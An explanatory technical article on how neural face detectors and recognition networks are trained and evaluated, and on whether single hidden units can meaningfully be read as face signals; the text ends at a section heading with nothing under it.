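# Face Detection and Recognition Networks: How They Are Trained and Whether Single Units Can Be Read as Face Signals

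## What a face network computes and what it means to read out a unit

A face detection network is a neural network that reports whether an image contains a face, and where. A face recognition network identifies the person in an image of a face, or reports whether two images show the same person. Both kinds learn from examples, without a hand-written rule for what a face looks like. The finished network is a large set of numbers that a training procedure, gradient descent, adjusted in small steps until the outputs were mostly right. Researchers have searched such networks for single units, or computing elements, that respond to faces. The significance of finding one depends on how often it also responds to things that are not faces, and on whether the rest of the network uses its response.

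### One image through a small network

Rowley, Baluja and Kanade (1998), in *Neural Network-Based Face Detection*, built a detector small enough to follow by hand. Its input is a window of 20 × 20 grey pixels, or 400 numbers, with the lighting evened out and the contrast stretched. The pixels feed into a layer of 26 units. Four units each take input from a 10 × 10 square of the window, sixteen from a 5 × 5 square, and six from overlapping horizontal stripes 20 pixels wide and 5 high. A single output unit combines the 26 results into one number between −1 (no face) and 1 (face). The networks in the experiments had two or three copies of this set of 26 units.

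A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias, φ the curve and a the activation, which is the number the unit outputs. Units still have this form in the large language and vision models examined in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026).

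An invented unit has two inputs, the average brightness of a strip where the eyes would be and of a strip where the cheeks would be, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The weights are −2 and +2, the bias is −0.5, and φ turns negative sums into zero. On a face with eye strip 0.3 and cheek strip 0.7, the sum is −0.6 + 1.4 − 0.5, so the activation is 0.3. On a blank wall, with 0.5 in both strips, the sum is −0.5 and the activation is 0. On these two images, the unit works as a simple face detector. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, by Viola and Jones, reports that the first feature selected in training their detector relied on the same contrast between eyes and cheeks. But a dark shelf above a white wall, with strips of 0.1 and 0.9, gives an activation of 1.1, more than three times the activation for the face.

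Units at the same depth form a layer, and a layer between input and output is a hidden layer. The 26 hidden units of the 1998 detector have 1,400 connections to the pixels, each with its own weight, and 26 more connections lead to the output. Rowley and colleagues chose the shapes of the input regions with parts of the face in mind. They wrote that the stripes might let units detect mouths or pairs of eyes, and the squares single eyes, noses or corners of the mouth. This was what they hoped the design would do, and one would have to measure a particular unit to know whether it became an eye detector.

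The system finds faces anywhere in a photograph by applying the same small network at every pixel position. It then shrinks the photograph by a factor of 1.2 and scans it again, so that larger faces fit the window. Convolutional networks also repeat a computation across positions, using groups of units called channels. All the units in a channel apply the same weights, each at a different position in the image. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, has 96 channels in its first layer, and each applies one 11 × 11 patch of weights every four pixels (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*). Pooling layers then keep only a channel's highest activation within each small neighbourhood. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels. The next two layers have 4,096 units each and do not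 share weights across positions, and the final layer has the 1,000 outputs.

A channel therefore produces a whole map of activations for each image. To say that "the channel responded", one must first reduce the map to a single number, usually its maximum or its average. The choice matters because a small face in a corner raises the maximum a lot but barely changes the average. Some papers use "unit" more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines it as any single number that can be computed from the network's input, including weighted combinations of many neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-describes activations using a large learned dictionary). Below, "unit" means a single computing element unless otherwise stated.

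### Detecting a face and recognising one

Rowley and colleagues distinguish face recognition from face detection by the classes involved. In recognition, the classes are different faces. Detection has only two classes, images with a face and images without one, and the second includes nearly everything a camera can photograph.

Detectors and recognition systems also produce different outputs. A detector's output indicates whether a window of the image contains a face. A recognition system, as *FAME* (2026) describes it, turns each of two face images into a list of numbers and computes how similar the two lists are. Each list, often 512 numbers long, is called a template. *SCOUT* (2026), contrasting face recognition with general image models, notes that the faces have typically been aligned and normalised beforehand. This means an earlier step has found each face, turned it upright and cropped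 it.

In normal use, every input to a recognition network is a face. A "face unit" that responded equally strongly to every face would add the same number to every template and wouldn't help tell two people apart, so there is no obvious reason for training to produce one. It is more natural to look for units that respond to something narrower, such as a beard, a turned head or one particular person. One can still test which units don't respond to pictures of chairs, but the network was never trained on such images. The evidence for recognition networks is also thinner, and *SCOUT* describes work on the internal mechanisms of biometric networks as limited so far.

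### Where the memory is

An ordinary feedforward network, where activations pass from input to output without looping back, stores what it has learned about faces in its weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. The activations are what the weights produce on the current image, so the phrase "memory unit" wrongly suggests that a particular unit holds the network's knowledge of faces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to explain networks by their internal workings, describes the learned parameters as implementing an algorithm and the activations as the intermediate steps of one run.

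If a network is shown a face and then a blank wall, the unit's activation on the wall is exactly what it would have been if the face had never appeared. In the two-strip example above, the weights −2 and +2 hold whatever information the unit has about eyes and cheeks, and they are the same for the face, the wall and the shelf. Weights elsewhere in the network also matter, because the unit's activation affects the output only through weights in later layers, and in a deep network earlier layers compute the unit's inputs.

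Recurrent networks are another matter, since they do have something that deserves the name of memory unit. A recurrent network processes a sequence, and at each step its units receive activations from the step before as well as the new input. In the type known as long short-term memory, or LSTM, a memory cell carries a number c from one step to the next by the rule

c(now) = f · c(before) + i · g

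where g is a candidate new value and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. With f near 1 and i near 0 the cell holds its old value, possibly for many steps. The formula for a feedforward unit has no term for "before".

The difference may also affect how selective units become. Gale and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Bowers and co-workers on small recurrent networks that modelled human short-term memory. Networks that had to recall a series of words developed some units with perfect selectivity for one letter or word. For example, a unit perfectly selective for "j" responded more strongly to every item containing that letter than to any item without it. Networks given words one at a time developed no such units. Bowers and co-workers attributed this to the need to keep several items active at once without blurring them together,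 which a network that classifies one picture at a time does not have to do. Gale and colleagues add that the recurrent networks were very small, so size alone might explain the contrast. Under either explanation, finding a perfectly selective unit in a recurrent network gives little reason to expect one in a face detector.

### Reading out a unit

A read-out is a rule that turns activations into a statement. The simplest kind compares one unit's activation, a, with a threshold θ. If a is greater than θ, the unit "fires" and the rule outputs "face"; otherwise it outputs "no face".

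The natural threshold for the output unit of the 1998 detector is 0, because training pushed the output towards 1 on faces and towards −1 on everything else. Rowley and colleagues counted any output above 0 as a detection. Training sets no such targets for a hidden unit, so the person studying it picks both θ and the label "face" afterwards. The network never applies this threshold. The next layer receives the unit's value, such as 0.3 or 1.1, multiplies it by a weight and adds the result to many others. A read-out of a hidden unit is therefore something the observer adds, and it needs calibration. The observer should also test it on images other than those that suggested it, as Oikarinen and colleagues advise for explanations of units in general, because some of its success on the original images is due to a lucky choice.

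Three numbers describe how a read-out performs at a given threshold. The hit rate, also called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of face windows on which the unit fires. The false alarm rate is the share of non-face windows on which it fires. Precision is the share of face windows among all windows on which the unit fires.

People mix up hit rate and precision all the time, and the mistake is expensive when faces are rare. Suppose a unit fires on 90% of face windows and on 1% of other windows, and that one window in 10,000 holds a face. Among 10,000 windows there is one face, which yields 0.9 hits on average. There are 9,999 other windows, and 1% of those is about 100 false alarms. So about 0.9 firings in every 100.9 are correct, and the precision is about 0.9%. In general, with hit rate h, false alarm rate f and base rate p (the share of windows that hold a face),

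precision = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The unit and its threshold stay the same in every row of the following table. Only the supply of windows changes.

| Windows with a face | Hits per million windows | False alarms per million windows | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 164,000 | 5.5 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

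A researcher who tests the unit on equal numbers of faces and non-faces gets the result in the first row and might well conclude that the unit is a face detector. The last row is realistic for the 1998 system. One of its test sets had 507 frontal faces in 130 images, and the system had to examine 83,099,211 windows, or about 164,000 for each face. (A detector usually fires at several neighbouring positions around a real face, so this count makes face windows seem somewhat rarer than they are, but the order of magnitude is the same.) Viola and Jones give about 50,000 windows for a typical image, with at most a few dozen faces among them. A false alarm rate of 1% would mean about 500 false alarms per image. Their finished detector found over 90% of faces with a false alarm rate of one in a million, or about one false alarm in every twenty images.

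At a base rate of one in 10,000, a unit with a 90% hit rate needs a false alarm rate of about 9 in 100,000 for half of its firings to be correct. That is less than a hundredth of the original 1%.

A unit with poor precision can still be useful to the network. The Viola and Jones detector is a chain of 38 stages, and a window counts as a face only if it passes all of them. As a first stage, they recommend a very fast classifier that almost never misses a face but lets through half of all non-faces, because it removes half the work with very little computation. Twenty such filters in a row would let through about one non-face in a million if their mistakes were independent, which in practice they are not quite. But a pass from any one of them would be very weak evidence that the window holds a face.

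### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and fewer hits. Gale and colleagues found an example in AlexNet, a unit that responds most strongly to photographs of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 98% were Monarchs, which makes it a Monarch detector as some earlier work used the term. But only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs in the image set were above that threshold, a hit rate of about 5%, and the unit's activation was zero for 72 Monarch photographs. Gale and colleagues then tried the lower threshold that maximizes hit rate minus false alarm rate, and reported that more than 99% of the images above it showed something other than a Monarch. (They call this figure a false alarm rate; in the terms used here it is one minus precision.) Precision was this low largely because of the base rate again, since only about one image in 580 was a Monarch.

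The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots hit rate against false alarm rate as the threshold θ moves from high to low. The area under it is 0.5 for a unit that responds at random and 1.0 for one that separates the two groups perfectly. This area is the probability that a randomly drawn face window gives a higher activation than a randomly drawn non-face window, with ties counted as half. If the unit with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate could only be on or off, its area would be 0.945. This high value is the same in every row of the table because each rate is calculated within its own group, so the proportion of face windows doesn't affect it.

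Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots, which show hit rate against false alarm rate, can mislead when positives are scarce. In their example, a classifier with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.4 has a precision of 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but only 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives. They recommend plotting precision against hit rate when positives are scarce. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally the better measure for comparing models. They show that it can unduly reward improvements in subpopulations where positives are more frequent.

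Their objection concerns which single number should rank competing models. The area under a curve doesn't tell us what one firing of one unit means. For that we need the precision at a stated threshold and base rate. We also need the hit rate, because a label that is too narrow lowers precision, while one that is too broad lowers the hit rate. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that fires on pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" gives a perfect hit rate but a precision of 0.67, and "animal" gives perfect precision but a hit rate of 0.5. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. A "face" unit could likewise turn out to be a unit for round pale things, or for faces seen from the left.

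### The questions to put to a unit

Five questions apply to every claim that a unit signals faces, and answering one well does not answer the others.

1. Does the unit respond to faces? The hit rate at a stated threshold answers this, and it matters which faces went into the test. Looking only at the images that drive a unit hardest cannot answer it, as the Monarchs with zero activation make plain.

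2. Does it stay silent otherwise? This calls for the false alarm rate on a wide range of other images, and then for precision at a realistic base rate. Landscapes and blank walls make an easy test, while balls, clock faces and hands make a harder one. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons in both artificial and biological networks often turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of thing.

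3. Does this hold on new kinds of image? Sharkey and colleagues describe a warning from language models. Human annotators read dramatically different meanings into the same directions in the activation space of BERT, a language model, depending on which dataset the example texts came from. A face unit that someone found in studio portraits may owe its record to the plain backgrounds.

4. Does the network use it? Everything so far is correlation between images and activations. A unit can track faces perfectly while the weights leading out of it are close to zero. To find out, one has to intervene, most simply by ablation: fix the unit's activation at zero or another set value and see what the network then does worse. Interventions bring troubles of their own, since they can push a network into states that never arose in training, where it may behave oddly for reasons unconnected with faces.

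5. Is the signal in this unit or spread over many? A unit may carry a real face signal that a hundred other units carry as well, or a weak share of one that becomes clear only in a weighted sum of them all. Ablation alone can mislead here, because removing one of a hundred copies may change nothing.

The newest large measurement relevant to the fifth question comes from Dravid and colleagues, who studied general language and vision models, not face networks. They looked for neurons whose activations match across independently trained models, reasoning that a neuron that responds to one important thing is more likely to recur in another model than one that responds to an accidental mixture. The number of shared neurons grew more slowly than the total neuron count, as a power of it with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times the neurons would have about four times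 as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall to 40% of its earlier value. The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest stayed comparatively unselective. If face networks behave the same way, which can't be inferred from these models alone, a larger network should contain more clean units, but a unit picked at random should be less likely to be one of them.

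## A face detector trained on labelled examples

The 1998 face detector started with random weights, so its first outputs had nothing to do with faces. To train it, Rowley and colleagues needed a large set of image windows, each labelled as face or non-face. The training procedure was already standard, but collecting the examples took more ingenuity.

### Choosing the faces and the non-faces

The detector's training faces came from nearly 1,050 photographs in databases at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard and on the World Wide Web. Researchers marked the eyes, the tip of the nose, and the corners and centre of the mouth on each face by hand. An alignment program then rotated, scaled and shifted each face to bring these marks as close as possible to their average positions. It recomputed the averages and repeated the process until the positions settled, which took no more than five rounds. The eyes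 of all the faces then lay at about the same pixels of the 20 × 20 window.

The alignment matters because each hidden unit in this network takes its input from one fixed patch of the window. A unit covering the 5 × 5 square where the left eye usually lies gets roughly the same part of the face from every training example, so it can develop weights that suit an eye. Without alignment, the same square might hold an eye in one example and a forehead in the next.

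The program made fifteen training windows from each aligned face by rotating it by up to 10 degrees, scaling it to between 90% and 110%, shifting it by up to half a pixel, and mirroring some of the copies. This gave about 16,000 face windows. The variations are small because they only have to cover the gaps between neighbouring positions and sizes in the scan.

Negative examples posed a harder problem. Any photograph without people contains thousands of windows that are not faces, but most of them show sky, wall or grass, and a network soon learns to reject those. The rare windows that look a bit like a face matter more, and nobody can list them in advance. Rowley and colleagues adapted a solution from Kah-Kay Sung, who had built a face detector at MIT:

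1. Start with 1,000 randomly generated images as the non-faces.
2. Train the network on the faces and the current non-faces.
3. Run it on a photograph of scenery with no faces in it, so that every detection is a mistake.
4. Pick up to 250 of these false alarms at random, add them to the non-faces, and return to step 2 with the current weights.

A typical run selected about 8,000 negative examples from the 146,212,178 windows in 120 scenery photographs, or roughly one in 18,000. Such examples are usually called hard negatives. They get harder as training goes on, because after a few rounds only fairly face-like windows still produce false alarms. An object that appears in none of the photographs cannot supply a negative example, so training does not ensure that the network will reject it.

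### One training step by hand

In each training step, the network computes its output for an example. A formula called the loss turns the difference between the output and the label into one number, which is larger for worse predictions. The training algorithm then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with another example.

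The smallest case is a detector with a single unit, two inputs and no bias. Its weighted sum is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its curve is the logistic function, which squeezes any sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

One can treat p as an estimate of the probability that the window holds a face. With y = 1 for the label "face" and y = 0 for "no face", the cross-entropy loss is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

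For a face, only the first term of the loss is nonzero. The loss is 0.01 if p is 0.99 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. It is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

Let the weights be (0.5, −0.25), the input (1, 2) and the label "face". Then z = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so p = 0.50 and the loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69.

The gradient consists of the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For a face, the loss changes with p at the rate −1/p, and p changes with z at the rate p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives −(1 − p), which equals p − y because y = 1. The formula p − y also holds for non-faces. Each weight affects z in proportion to its own input, so the slope for weight i is (p − y)xᵢ. Here the slopes are −0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and −0.5 × 2 = −1.0.

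The update multiplies each slope by a learning rate, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. The weights become (0.55, −0.15). The same input now gives z = 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, which raises the output to 0.56 and lowers the loss to 0.58. A second step on the same example would raise the output to 0.62. If the label had been "no face", the first step would have changed the weights to (0.45, −0.35) and lowered the output to 0.44.

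A step that improves the output for one example can worsen it for another, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose the training set also contains a non-face with input (1, 1). The step raises its output from 0.56 to 0.60, when it should be lower. Repeating such steps over thousands of examples turns the conflicting adjustments into a compromise, which can only be as good as the examples.

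Rowley and colleagues trained the 1998 network on targets of 1 and −1, using what they call standard error backpropagation with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one. At that time, error backpropagation usually meant minimising the squared difference between output and target, whereas most detectors now use cross-entropy. The training loop is otherwise the same.

### Why a hidden unit has no label of its own

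Training directly raises the output unit's activation on images labelled as faces and lowers it on the others, so a high value is supposed to indicate a face.

The error at the output reaches a hidden unit through the weight that connects them. If the unit has activation h and the weight is v, a small rise in h changes the loss at the rate (p − y)v. On a face (y = 1) with p = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the rate is −0.4, so training adjusts the unit's incoming weights to raise h. If v is −0.8, the rate is +0.4, and training lowers h on the same face. Since v started as a random number, chance largely decides whether the unit begins learning to respond to faces or to other things. Backpropagation repeats this calculation backwards through the network, one layer at a time.

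The loss also does not fully determine which unit does what. The smaller of the two main 1998 networks had two copies of the 26 hidden units, so each patch of the window fed a pair of them. Swapping all the weights of such a pair leaves the network's output the same for every possible image. If the activation curve is symmetrical about zero, the output also stays the same when the signs of a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight are all reversed. The unit is then most active where it used to be least active. The training procedure does not favour the version in which high activation goes with a face.

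Each hidden unit learns whatever lowers the loss, given what the other units already do. It might respond to a dark patch where an eye should be, or to a background texture that used to cause false alarms, in which case it would reach the output through a negative weight. Hard negatives make the second outcome more likely than random non-faces would, but Rowley and colleagues did not check individual hidden units to see whether it occurred.

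Their results do show how much networks with nearly the same performance can differ. They trained four networks from two designs, using each design twice with the scenery photographs in a different order. Working alone, each network found between 90.9% and 92.1% of the 507 test faces and made between 738 and 945 false detections. The networks found roughly the same faces, but their false detections rarely coincided, so requiring two networks to agree removed most of these errors. The labels determined how the networks responded to clear faces but allowed them to differ on much else.

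### The parts of the face that mattered

Rowley and colleagues tested which part of the 20 × 20 pixel window the network's decision depended on. They divided the window into 100 squares of 2 × 2 pixels, replaced one square at a time with random noise in every image of a test set, and measured how much the network's error grew. Noise over the eyes increased the error most, followed by noise over the nose and then the mouth. The order was the same in both networks they tested.

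Errors on real photographs fit this result. In a set of portraits, most of the people whose frontal faces the system missed wore glasses that reflected light into the camera, which made the eyes brighter than the skin around them. The system could still detect faces with one eye hidden, but less reliably, and covering the nose or mouth reduced detection less. It also found some hand-drawn faces, although its training set contained only photographs.

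The noise test intervenes on pixels, not on units. The smaller network has 52 hidden units (the paper prints 58, but two sets of 26 make 52, and only 52 reproduces its figure of 2,905 connections), and the test would give the same result whether the information about the eyes passed through two of them or thirty. The test also combines errors on faces with errors on non-faces, most of which were presumably face-like because they were hard negatives from the training of other networks. A region can therefore score as important because it helps to rule faces out.

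### How well the 1998 system worked

The complete system combined several networks and merged overlapping detections, and the rule for combining them determined the balance between missed faces and false detections. Under the strictest rule, two networks had to detect a face at the same place and scale, and the system found 77.9% of the 507 faces. When a detection by either network was enough, it found 90.3%. The paper's introduction has a slightly higher figure, 90.5%. Over the whole test set, the combined systems made between 2 and 185 false detections.

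Rowley and colleagues preferred an intermediate version, which found 86.2% of the faces with one false detection per 3,613,009 windows. It found 437 faces and made 23 false detections, a precision of about 95%, even though very few of the windows contained faces.

All 507 faces were frontal. Rowley's 1999 thesis extended the method to tilted faces and faces turned away from the camera. The version for tilted faces found 85.7% of 223 faces, but the version for turned faces found only 56.2% of 96. A face in profile has fewer stable features, and more of the window shows background.

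### One pass over the whole image

The 1998 method took about 383 seconds to search a 320 × 240 image with two networks on a workstation of the time, because it processed 246,766 windows one by one. Neighbouring windows share nearly all their pixels, so most of this work was repetition. A convolutional network avoids this by computing each channel's map once for the entire image and using it at every position. Rowley and colleagues knew of an earlier detector that saved work this way, but they could not use the same approach because their lighting correction treated each window separately.

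*RetinaFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that many later systems have copied in part. Its backbone is a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, which had already learned to classify photographs into thousands of categories. As an image passes through the network, the feature maps become coarser and each position in them summarises a larger area. RetinaFace takes maps at five levels of coarseness and adds information from the coarser maps to the finer ones, a design known as a feature pyramid. It finds small faces on the fine maps and large faces on the coarse ones, so it doesn't need to scan many shrunken copies of the photograph, although Deng, Guo and colleagues still did so to get the best benchmark scores.

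RetinaFace places three square reference boxes, called anchors, at every position of every map. The three differ slightly in size. A 640 × 640 image has 102,300 anchors, from 16 to 406 pixels wide, and three quarters of them belong to the finest map. They serve the same purpose as the windows in the 1998 system. For each anchor, the network outputs a face score, four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to fit the face, and the coordinates of five landmarks (the eye centres, nose tip and mouth corners). Another branch predicts a three-dimensional model of the face.

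Each anchor's training label depends on its overlap with the faces that people have marked. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. An anchor with an IoU above 0.5 counts as a face and one below 0.3 as background, while training ignores those in between. If a face fills a box 16 pixels wide, an anchor of the same size that lies 4 pixels to the side has an IoU of 0.6 and becomes a positive example. At 8 pixels the IoU is 0.33 and training ignores the anchor. At 9 pixels the IoU is 0.28 and the anchor becomes a negative example, even though it contains almost half the face.

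The loss for one anchor is a weighted sum:

L = L(face score) + 0.25 y L(box) + 0.1 y L(landmarks) + 0.01 y L(3D model)

Here y is again 1 for a face and 0 for background, so only anchors on faces contribute to the last three terms. The first term is cross-entropy. RetinaFace computes one score for "face" and one for "not face" and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function. With two classes, this is the same as applying the logistic function from the worked example to the difference between the scores.

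Deng and colleagues tested whether the extra tasks improve face detection. Adding the landmark term raised accuracy on the hardest test images from 91.29% to 91.69%. The 3D term alone made no difference (91.28%), and the two together gave 91.86%. These gains are small, and randomness in training could account for part of them. But adding landmarks means that more of the network's outputs have meanings that people assigned. This required the researchers to mark the landmarks on 84,600 training faces.

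None of the training labels specify what a hidden channel should respond to. Each of the five maps has 256 channels, and the face score at a position comes from weighted sums of all 256 activations there. A single strong face channel could produce a good score, but so could a hundred weak ones. Earlier training on general photographs had already shaped the backbone's weights, so a channel in RetinaFace that responds to faces might have done so before training on labelled face boxes began.

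### Keeping easy negatives from taking over

More than 99% of the anchors in RetinaFace are background, and most of these are easy. An easy negative pushes the weights very little because its p − y is close to zero, but together the easy negatives can outweigh the faces. Suppose an image has 200 anchors on faces, each with p = 0.5, and 102,100 background anchors, each with p = 0.01. The faces contribute a total push of 100 and the background contributes 1,021, which only lowers scores that are already low.

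RetinaFace addresses this problem with online hard example mining, a faster version of the 1998 procedure. The 1998 system searched for its mistakes between rounds of training, whereas RetinaFace selects them afresh for every batch of images. It keeps only the background anchors with the highest loss, at a ratio of at least three negatives to each positive. In the example above, a ratio of exactly three would keep 600 of the 102,100 background anchors.

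TinaFace, a detector from 2020, instead uses focal loss, which keeps all the anchors but multiplies each one's cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves. For a negative, the factor is p^γ, where p is the predicted probability of a face and γ is often 2. With γ = 2, an easy negative with p = 0.01 keeps 0.01% of its ordinary loss, and a false alarm with p = 0.9 keeps 81%.

The balance of face sizes in the training data also matters. In *Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2021) present SCRFD, a family of detectors designed for images 640 pixels wide. At that width, 78.93% of the faces in the hardest part of the standard test set are smaller than 32 × 32 pixels. Earlier training had mostly cropped the photographs and enlarged the crops, which made small faces bigger. Guo and colleagues also allowed crops up to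 twice the length of the photograph's short edge, filling the empty margin with plain colour, so that many faces shrank. This raised the number of positive anchors at the 16-pixel scale from 72,300 to 118,300 per pass through the training set.

They then looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation among a network's layers. They trained 320 random designs and found that the best ones put about 80% of the backbone's computation in the early stages, where the maps are still fine. Redistributing computation this way, first across the backbone and then across the whole detector, raised accuracy on the hardest images from 74.47% to 77.87% with the same total computation. SCRFD assigns faces of about 16 to 32 pixels to its finest map and faces of about 256 to 512 pixels to its coarsest. A search for face units in such a detector would therefore probably have to cover several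 layers, and a channel that responded to large faces on the coarsest map could be useless for detecting small ones.

### Results on WIDER FACE

Nearly all these systems report results on WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 photographs with 393,703 marked faces, many of them tiny, blurred or partly hidden. Its test faces fall into three nested sets, Easy, Medium and Hard, where Hard includes the other two. The score is average precision (AP). *LIMO* (2025) explains how to compute it for a similar benchmark. One ranks all detections by confidence, matches them to the marked faces at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and plots precision against hit rate going down the ranking. AP is the area under this curve.

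*Weave Mamba Fusion* (Kim and Jung, 2026) introduces a very small detector, WeaveFace, and compares it with earlier ones on the validation images. The table below gives some of the paper's figures, in per cent. MTCNN is a chain of small networks from 2016.

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinaFace | 37.98 | 97.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
| RetinaFace (ResNet-50) | 29.50 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
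| SCRFD-10GF | 3.86 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| SCRFD-0.5GF | 0.57 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 86.2 |
| WeaveFace | 0.34 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 87.1 |
| MTCNN | 0.12 | 85.1 | 82.0 | 60.7 |

RetinaFace, the most accurate detector in this comparison, is six years old, and recent progress has been in making detectors smaller. WeaveFace comes within about four points of RetinaFace on the Hard set with roughly a ninetieth of the parameters. It combines fine and coarse feature maps in a new way. Kim and Jung trained it with the same kinds of loss term as RetinaFace (without the 3D model), the same rules for matching anchors to faces and the same method of selecting hard negatives.

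The scores in the table come from running each detector on several enlarged and reduced copies of every photograph. Guo and colleagues found that TinaFace's score on the Hard set fell from 93.4% to 81.4% when it ran on a single 640-pixel-wide copy of each photograph, which took less than a two-hundredth of the computation. At that size, the largest SCRFD model scored 3.86 points higher than TinaFace.

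A high score on WIDER FACE doesn't guarantee a high score on other kinds of photograph. *InfantFace* (2026) tested three ready-made detectors, MTCNN, SCRFD and DSFD, on newborn babies in clinical settings. They had scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on test images from WIDER FACE (presumably an easier selection than the Hard set), but on the newborns they scored 0.54, 0.81 and 0.85 respectively. *Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* (2026) found that RetinaFace and MTCNN make larger counting errors as the number of faces in an image grows, but this does not show that each face in a crowd is harder to find. A detector that always missed one face in ten would be off by one in a group of ten and by ten in a crowd of a hundred.

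### Has anyone looked at the units inside a face detector?

There seems to be no published study that records single hidden units in a dedicated face detector on faces and a wide range of other images, then silences those units to see whether detection gets worse. Rowley's 1999 thesis analyses individual networks only with the noise test and ROC curves. One likely reason is that a detector already has an output that means "face", so an engineer who wants that signal doesn't need to look for it in a hidden layer.

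The nearest case is *Faceness-Net* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2017), which used a network's internal activations as part of a face detector. The researchers trained a convolutional network to classify attributes of faces, such as hair colour, from uncropped photographs, without labels for where the hair or the mouth was. They observed that detectors for parts of the face still emerged inside it, and they based their method on this observation.

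An earlier version of the work, *From Facial Parts Responses to Face Detection* (2015), explains how the read-out works. Five networks, which can share their deeper layers, each produce a map of where one part of the face seems to be. The system then takes candidate boxes from a general-purpose method for proposing objects and checks whether the parts are in plausible places. For hair, it divides the response in the upper part of the box by the response in the lower part, since hair usually sits at the top of a face. The average over the parts is the box's "faceness" score, so a face with a covered mouth can still score well from its hair and eyes. A further network, trained with labelled faces, makes the final decision and adjusts the box.

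This is good evidence that a network can learn where the parts of a face are without location labels, and that another program can use the result. It is weaker evidence about single units. Each part map is a weighted average over all the maps in the top convolutional layer, so the signal for hair or a mouth may come from the combination rather than from any one channel. The attribute labels also steered the network towards particular parts, since it can hardly learn hair colour without responding to hair. And because the final network was itself trained on faces, the accuracy of the whole system doesn't measure how often a part map responds to something that is not a face.

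Experiments on single face units have therefore used other kinds of network, including some that never had the task of finding a face.

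## A recognition network trained to tell people apart

After a detector finds a face, the recognition network assigns it a template. Two photographs of the same person should get similar templates, even if they were taken ten years apart, and photographs of two strangers should get different templates, even if the lighting is the same.

### From a photograph to a decision

At an airport passport gate, a camera photographs the traveller and a computer compares the picture with the one in the passport. Both pictures go through the first three of these steps:

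1. A detector finds the face and its five landmarks.
2. An alignment program brings the landmarks to standard positions and crops the picture to 112 × 112 pixels.
3. The recognition network converts the crop, which is 37,632 numbers in colour, into a template of 512 numbers.
4. The computer calculates how similar the two templates are.
5. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the gate opens.

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used these sizes, and later systems often keep them. *Deep learning and face recognition* (Balaban, 2015) describes how Facebook's DeepFace system of 2014 used a more elaborate alignment, building a three-dimensional model of each face and turning it to the front, while a Google system a year later, trained on far more photographs, only centred the face roughly.

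The usual measure in step 4 is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two templates a and b:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. For example, the two-number templates (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) changes neither result, because the cosine depends only on direction. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, so 0.3 is high for templates of two different people.

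The threshold in step 5 allows two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person image pairs that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person image pairs that it rejects. The FMR is therefore a false alarm rate, and the FNMR is one minus the hit rate. *Annex 12* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts a false match whenever the score equals or exceeds the threshold.

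The effect of an FMR depends on how many comparisons the system makes. At an FMR of one in a million, a passport gate that compares each traveller with one photograph would rarely let an impostor through, but a police search of 12 million stored templates would return about 12 wrong people on average. Searches therefore need a much stricter threshold, or a person who checks the candidates. NIST's examples include a police investigation after a crime, which needs no threshold, and aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare because people seldom step in.

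### Classification over identities

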